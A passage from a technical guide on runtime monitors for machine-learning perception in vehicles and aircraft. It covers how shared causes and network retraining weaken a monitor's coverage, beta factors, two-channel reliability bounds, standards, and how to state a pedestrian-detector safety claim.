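where σ measures the group's spread. At *d* = σ the degree is 0.5, and at twice that distance it is 0.2. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss an object.

Salvi and colleagues trained the rules on 6,127 BDD100K images and the errors that a YOLOv5 detector made on them. Two of the ten resulting groups represented unreliable conditions, one of them very dark city streets on clear nights. The team excluded both from the conditions in which the car may use the detector. They then tested the monitor on the 87% of 2,626 further images that remained, or about 2,285.

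The fuzzy monitor raised alarms on 3.2% of these images. It caught 4.2% of the images with a missed object, barely more than random alarms at the same rate would catch. The detector missed a car in the danger zone ahead on only about 11 images, and the monitor caught none of them. Random alarms at the same rate would also catch none about 70% of the time, so the sample is too small to judge how well the monitor catches these misses. A neural network given the same inputs caught about 85% of the dangerous misses, but it raised false alarms on 77% of all images.

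Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the exclusions, which had already removed the worst conditions. That is plausible for the dangerous misses but less convincing for missed objects in general, since about 41% of the remaining images still contained a missed object. The published totals also imply error rates from 40% to 47% for the same detector, which should have the same rate in every comparison. Their claim that the fuzzy monitor improves safety more than its competitors doesn't follow from these results.

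The approach is still useful because it runs without the network's weights but learns from the network's errors. This gives it some information about the conditions in which the network does poorly. Engineers can read the rules, use them to decide when the car shouldn't drive itself, and update them after retraining the network. In the study, people had labelled the weather and type of road, but a car has to get these values from another source. A rain sensor, a clock and a map keep the monitor separate, whereas a network that estimates the weather from camera images makes the monitor and the perception network both depend on the camera again.

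### Two designs for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the car drives in towns at up to 50 kilometres per hour, and its computer has 25 milliseconds available for monitoring in each 100-millisecond frame. Both designs keep a small error predictor that runs on YOLOv8's feature grids and takes 2 milliseconds. All times here are assumptions that a team would replace with measurements.

Design A adds a foundation encoder that processes the camera image and a trained component that compares its features with YOLOv8's, as Zimmermann and colleagues did. The encoder needs 60 milliseconds per image, so at 20 milliseconds per frame it finishes one image every three frames. Design B adds a laser scanner and a geometric rule, which takes 20 milliseconds per scan. The rule removes points on the road surface, groups the rest, and raises an alarm if a group taller than half a metre is in the car's path for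 two consecutive scans without a matching box from YOLOv8.

In design A, if a person appears just after the encoder has taken an image, the next image comes 300 milliseconds later and its result 300 milliseconds after that. The car travels 8.3 metres in that time. In design B, the delay is at most about 300 milliseconds, or 4.2 metres. The car needs another 21 metres to react and stop, so the worst-case total is 29 metres for A and 25 for B.

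| Item | Design A: foundation encoder | Design B: laser scanner and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shared | Not shared by the rule |
| Preprocessing | Shared, unless the encoder receives the full-size image | Not shared by the rule |
| YOLOv8's layers up to the grids | Shared by the trained part | Not shared by the rule |
| Training images and labels | Partly shared, because the trained part learns from labelled failures | Not shared by the rule |
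| Processor | Shared | Shared |
| Fog and objects that block the view | Shared | Largely shared |

Design A detects the woman in the dark coat only if the encoder's summary of the whole image preserves a small figure, or if the labelled failures included enough people like her. The colour of her coat matters much less in design B. At 30 metres, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall would return about 14 points if the scanner's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 1 degree apart vertically. If she leans against the wall, her points merge with the wall's, but then she is usually outside the car's path.

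Design B is the better choice for this car. It removes more of the shared causes, responds faster and checks directly for the missed person. The scanner adds to the price of every car, and the rule will sometimes react to a hanging branch or a blown plastic bag. At 10 scans per second, one false alarm in 10,000 scans means 3.6 an hour, each of which slows the car. The error predictor adds its own false alarms, so the team has to set both thresholds together.

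At 100 kilometres per hour the car needs about 69 metres to react and stop. At that distance the same person returns only about two points, so the rule would miss her or react to noise. Design A or a longer-range scanner would be more useful there. Design A would also be better if the main concern were unfamiliar scenes, such as a new country, provided YOLOv8 is not replaced by a detector built on the same encoder. Before committing, the team should record both designs' outputs on the same drives and count how many of YOLOv8's missed pedestrians each one also misses.

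## Stating the monitor's benefit in a safety argument

A safety argument needs a figure for how much the monitor adds. Multiplying the separately measured failure rates of the network and the monitor gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently, which a shared backbone makes doubtful. For the car in the earlier example, with rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100, the product is one joint failure in 100,000 encounters. The method is attractive because measuring the two rates separately takes far less driving than measuring the joint rate directly. It also seems to let the team replace the network every month and keep the monitor's figure.

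Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory, because a monitor's coverage depends on the system it monitors. The valid form looks almost the same:

joint failure rate = network error rate × conditional miss rate

By definition, the joint failure rate is the network's error rate times the monitor's miss rate on those errors, whether or not the two share a backbone. But the miss rate has to be measured on errors that this version of the network makes in the conditions where the car will drive. If the network makes 100 errors in 100,000 encounters and the monitor misses 40% of them, the car has 40 joint failures, compared with one if the monitor missed 1%.

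The same care applies to two detectors that check each other. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which two cameras with different detection algorithms each find 85% of vehicles, so the claimed chance that both miss a vehicle is about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). They accept this figure only with test results showing that the two fail independently, and they ask for more care when both algorithms use the same input. If the second detector misses 40% of the vehicles that the first one misses, the chance that both miss a vehicle is 6% (0.15 × 0.40).

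### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Terrosi and colleagues tested what happens to a fixed monitor as the network it checks is trained further. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they trained one network to drive a car by turning sensor data into pedal and steering commands, which is more than a perception network does. They saved this controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5.

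The monitor shared no weights with the controller and used no machine learning. It took its data from a simulated laser scanner, which the controller did not use. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead, and it braked if the object was too near for the car to stop.

Each stage used 2,400 driving scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each starting point had a route through 15 other places. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

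The controller first drove each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, leaving it unclear whether the monitor would have caught it. Coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. The table gives the results at the default level.

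| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The controller's own crash rate fell by 42% from C2 to C5, yet the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often with C5 than with C2. Over 100 km, C2 alone would have crashed 50 times, and the monitor would have prevented 38 of those crashes. C5 alone would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor would have prevented about 17. Training removed 21 crashes, and the number the monitor prevented fell by about the same amount, which suggests that training mostly removed crashes the monitor could already prevent.

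A team that reused C2's coverage for C5 would have predicted 0.29 × 0.24 = 0.070 crashes per km, a little over half the measured rate. Averaged over the four traffic levels, its prediction would have been 0.107 crashes per km against a measured 0.174, an underestimate of 39%.

The difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could be chance, since each level had only 600 scenarios. The evidence is better at the other levels. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. C5 with the monitor was worse than C2 with the monitor at all four levels.

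Since the scanner and the braking rule stayed the same, the fall in coverage came from the mix of dangerous situations that the controller left for the monitor. The same could happen to the laser rule in the second design for the pedestrian detector. Suppose a new version of YOLOv8 detects nearly everyone standing in the open road, whom the rule would also have caught, but still misses people who step out from behind a van, whom the scanner detects too late. The rule's coverage would then fall, even though the rule doesn't use YOLOv8's weights.

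Choosing training images from the monitor's alerts is common and could reduce coverage further, a possibility Terrosi and colleagues raise. Suppose a network misses 1,000 people and the monitor catches 600 of these errors. The team labels the 600 frames with alarms and retrains the network on them, which fixes 300 of the errors. The network now misses 700 people, and the monitor still misses 400 of these errors, so the conditional miss rate has risen from 40% to 57%. The car is no more dangerous, because there are still 400 joint failures, but a team that kept using the old rate would report 280.

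Terrosi and colleagues don't offer their numbers as estimates for real vehicles, because their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real one. They say their tests show that the effect can occur, but not whether it is common. They followed only one controller through training, and they want others to repeat the training to see how often coverage falls.

The set-up also prevented the monitor from causing accidents, whereas a real monitor could cause one by braking hard in front of another car. A controller might even learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor did not interrupt them. False alarms were also frequent. At the default level they occurred in about 0.6% of C5's simulation steps, or one every 17 seconds on average at ten steps a second, though they probably came in bursts.

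### The beta factor

Engineers who build redundant hardware often describe shared causes with a single number, the beta factor. β is the share of a part's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each part fails with probability *p*, then for small *p*

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose two identical pressure sensors each fail on one demand in 1,000 (a demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act). If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail (β = 5%), both fail about once in 20,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Almost all the risk of both failing comes from shared causes, so making each sensor a little more reliable helps much less than removing a shared cause.

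A network and its monitor are not twins, because the monitor has to act only when the network is wrong. The idea still carries over if β stands for the share of network errors whose cause also silences the monitor, and *m* for the monitor's miss rate on the remaining errors:

conditional miss rate = β + (1 − β)*m*

With *m* = 1% and β = 10%, the conditional miss rate is 10.9%. The car from the opening example then has about 11 joint failures in 100,000 encounters instead of one. Even with β = 1%, it has about two.

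For hardware, engineers can choose the beta factor, β, from records of past failures and a checklist of how well the parts are separated. Nobody has such records for a particular perception network and its monitor, and β would also vary with conditions. In the runway tests, for example, the logit monitor missed about 80% of the detector's errors on ordinary images and about 94% under heavy noise. A team that has measured β on its own errors has already counted the joint failures, so it can quote the conditional miss rate directly. The beta factor is more useful for causes that seldom occur in road tests, such as a power fault that stops both the network and the monitor.

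### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers can multiply two separately obtained numbers in one case, described in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). The paper considers a complex channel A, which fails occasionally, and a channel B so simple that it may never fail. It was inspired by the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where the main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. Either system can shut the reactor down.

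Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and a perfect B never fails. So a system failure requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. For a given *p*_A, knowing that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A fails on this particular demand.
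4. So P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

The third step fails for two ordinary channels, whose joint failure rate includes the covariance from the earlier formulas.

In practice the engineers don't know *p*_A and *p*_B and have to estimate them, and a mistake common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, would spoil both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate probability *C*:

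P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

With *C* = 0.00001, *P*_A = 0.001 and *P*_B = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002, half of which comes from *C*. The choice of *C* reflects the practice of British assessors, who often refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system.

A learned monitor rarely qualifies as channel B. A single failure during final testing destroys the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby require the team to replace the whole channel when that happens. A monitor with a measured conditional miss rate of 40% has already failed many times. Engineers also need a precise statement of what the monitor must do before they can prove that it works. "Raise an alarm when the network has missed a pedestrian" isn't precise enough, because it doesn't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Zhao, Littlewood and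 colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a monitor that misses even one error in 100 is far from quasi-perfect.

The laser rule in the pedestrian example comes closer, since engineers could prove that its code does what the rule describes. But to be perfect, the rule must also meet the safety requirement. A rule that ignores anything shorter than half a metre will miss a person lying on the road, even if its code is correct. The braking rule that Terrosi and colleagues used was of this kind, and it failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of the controller's crashes.

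The argument suits a much narrower monitor, such as a timer that raises an alarm if YOLOv8 has produced no output for 150 milliseconds. A team could test the timer exhaustively and claim with some confidence that it never fails. The argument would then cover a stalled network, but not a person the network fails to detect.

Littlewood and Rushby also describe an incident that shows how other software can block a working monitor's warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft relied on whichever seemed healthier. That one could no longer send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The crew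 landed safely in Amsterdam.

If a car ignores the laser alarm whenever the camera network reports high confidence, the check still depends on the network it checks. The safety argument therefore has to cover every step from the alarm to the brakes.

### Modelling the whole loop

A single network error seldom causes an accident, because the car or aircraft moves only a little before it takes another picture and may correct itself. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate the risk over a sequence of such steps for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it.

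One analysis of TaxiNet replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The table divides the aircraft's heading angle into three classes (left, straight and right) and lists how often TaxiNet confused them on 11,108 images. When the aircraft pointed right, TaxiNet gave "right" for 51.6% of the images, "straight" for 37.7% and "left" for 10.7%. A Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, draws an estimate from this table, has a simple controller steer by it, and updates the aircraft's position. A program called a model checker then computes the exact probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps.

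A run-time guard can reject an image before the controller uses it. The guard consists of rules about the values of neurons in TaxiNet's last layers, so it is a shared-backbone monitor. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after ten consecutive failures it enters a safe state. The guard passed 82.1% of the test images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues rebuilt the table from only the images that passed the guard, rather than multiplying two separate error rates, so the new table includes the errors that the network makes and the guard misses. TaxiNet had the right angle class for 70% of all images and for 76% of those that passed. Based on the counts, the guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong estimates, a conditional miss rate of 66%. It also rejected 11% of the correct ones. The share of right-pointing images that TaxiNet read as "left", the most dangerous confusion,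 dropped from 10.7% to 4.8%. In the model, the guard lowered the probability of an accident.

The model has a serious weakness for this purpose, because it draws every estimate and guard result independently. With a 17.9% chance of failing each check, the chance of ten failures in a row is about three in 100 million, so the modelled system almost never gives up. In reality, low sun may spoil every image for several seconds. If only one failed check in 100 came from a cause that lasts for ten images, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 0.2%, some 50,000 times as high. The model also understates the effect of persistent network errors on safety, because a wrong estimate that lasts for ten images steers the aircraft much further off course than ten unrelated errors, which partly cancel out.

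A team could fix this by adding the cause to the model as a state, "glare" or "no glare", with its own table and its own chance of continuing from one image to the next. The team would need recorded sequences to estimate those chances, because single images don't show how long a problem lasts. The model also assumes that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the test images. This excludes the situations that OOD monitors are meant to detect, so the result supports a claim only about familiar conditions.

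### Standards and regulators

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers both kinds of dependence described earlier, a shared cause and a failure that spreads from one part to the other. Under the standard, engineers may split a strict safety requirement between two parts and develop each to a less demanding level only if the parts are sufficiently independent. A network and a monitor that share a backbone can't meet that condition for faults in the backbone.

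However, the standard doesn't fit perception errors well because, as Törngren and colleagues explain, it concentrates on hardware faults and on systematic faults such as design mistakes. A camera network that fails to detect a woman in a dark coat may have neither. They list such performance limits as a separate source of danger, one that will always be present to some degree. Their design principles for a supervising channel include avoiding common causes of failure, but they also require the car to move to a safe state if the supervisor itself fails.

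Two newer documents are more relevant: ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on autonomous products. Bloomfield and colleagues count UL 4600 among the approaches that set goals and rely on a structured safety case instead of prescribing methods. Under such an approach, the developer has to argue for the monitor's independence, and an assessor has to judge that argument. A claim of compliance should name the edition and the clause.

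Törngren and colleagues report that DO-178B, a guideline for aircraft software, discourages developers from relying mainly on redundancy from several separately written versions of a program, because the benefit is very hard to quantify. According to Littlewood and Rushby, assessors of civil nuclear systems in the UK use a recommended limit for common-cause faults, which rules out claiming a probability below one in 100,000.

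Regulators are still developing rules for learned components in aircraft. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each field of aviation. A proposal can change before it becomes binding, so the builder of a runway monitor should record which version the safety argument follows.

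No standard can supply the conditional miss rate of a particular pair, which the team still has to measure.

### A claim for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the team has chosen the laser scanner and geometric rule from the second design, together with the small error predictor that reads YOLOv8's features. After testing, it could write:

> Network version 7 draws no box around a pedestrian in the car's path, and monitor version 7 raises no timely alarm, in at most 2.6 of 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to daytime driving in towns at up to 50 km/h, without fog or snow.

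The evidence for this claim is an invented set of 60,000 encounters, labelled by people who did not see the network's boxes. YOLOv8 missed the pedestrian in 60 encounters, and the monitor raised a timely alarm in 51 of them. The other nine are joint failures, a rate of 1.5 in 10,000 encounters. Under the rule for bounds given earlier, the numerator is 15.7 for nine failures, compared with 3 for none, so the upper bound is 15.7/60,000, or 2.6 in 10,000.

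Without the monitor, the rate would be 10 in 10,000, so the monitor reduced the measured rate by a factor of 6.7. If the team had instead tested the monitor on actors stepping into a clear road, it might have found a miss rate of 2%. Multiplying 10 in 10,000 by 2% would have given 0.2 in 10,000, less than a seventh of the measured rate.

The team should also report what each part of the monitor contributes. Suppose the laser rule alone caught 47 of the 60 errors and the error predictor, which shares YOLOv8's backbone, caught 22, of which the rule also caught 18. Even if the predictor's AUROC is respectable, its benefit in this argument is four more errors caught out of 60, which must be weighed against the false alarms it adds. Many teams would keep it if it caused one extra slowdown an hour, but they probably shouldn't if it caused ten.

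The claim covers only what happens up to the alarm. Brake tests and driving trials are needed to show separately whether the car then stops in time and whether the braking endangers anyone behind it.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down the reasons for doubting a claim, which they call defeaters, and answering each one. The list for this claim might begin as follows.

| Reason for doubt | What would answer it |
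|---|---|
| The labellers overlooked some of the people that YOLOv8 missed | A second group labels a sample of the drives with the help of the laser data |
| Most of the nine joint failures came from one street in low sun | A count by drive and place, with a bound that treats each drive as one trial |
| A fault outside the test stops both the camera network and the laser rule | Deliberate faults in power, timing and wiring, plus a separate allowance for common causes |
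| The car drives on into fog or darkness | A test of the sensors and rules that end automated driving there |
| Other software overrides the laser alarm | Tests that follow each alarm through to the brakes |

According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a safety claim holds only within the defined operating domain, the set of conditions for which the developers have assured the system. The claim above does not cover night. If YOLOv8 misses far more people at night, the daytime figures would not show it.

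#### What forces a new measurement

Hodge and colleagues also require developers to maintain the safety case throughout the system's life and to log any violation that would invalidate it. A joint failure is difficult to log because neither the network nor the monitor reports a problem. The team has to look for joint failures through hard braking by human drivers, near misses, and random samples of ordinary footage that people label afterwards.

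| Change | What the team has to measure again |
|---|---|
| Retrained or fine-tuned network | Network errors, the predictor's fit and threshold, joint failures and false alarms |
| New confidence threshold or overlap filter | Network errors, joint failures and false alarms |
| New camera, lens or image size | Everything, after checking whether the network needs retraining |
| New version of the monitor or a new alarm threshold | Joint failures and false alarms |
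| New city, season or speed limit | All figures, in the new condition |
| More joint failures in service than the claim allows | The cause first, with the claim withdrawn in the meantime |

Retraining matters most because it happens often and because regression testing, the usual check, doesn't reveal the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression testing to show that a retrained algorithm performs as well as the old one. C5 would have passed easily, since it crashed much less often than C2 when both drove without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the learned part and the monitor together every time the learned part changes, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

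Collecting 60,000 encounters at 20 an hour takes 3,000 hours of driving, which no team will repeat for a monthly release. Replaying recorded drives through the new version requires less driving. Replay suits a perception network better than a driving controller because the boxes the network outputs don't change what the camera recorded. The team still needs some new drives for each release.

If a separate monitor stays unchanged when the perception network is updated, the team has less to recheck. On the same recorded drives, the monitor responds to a missed person the same way in every release, so joint failures can increase only through errors that the old network didn't make. The team can examine those one by one. Suppose version 8 of the network misses 45 people, 38 of whom version 7 also missed. The team already knows how the monitor responds to those 38 and has to check only the seven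 new cases.

This shortcut doesn't work for the error predictor, because the team has to rebuild it after retraining and its old alarms don't predict its new ones. Until the team has the new count, the safety argument should use the network's own error rate for version 8, with no credit for the monitor.
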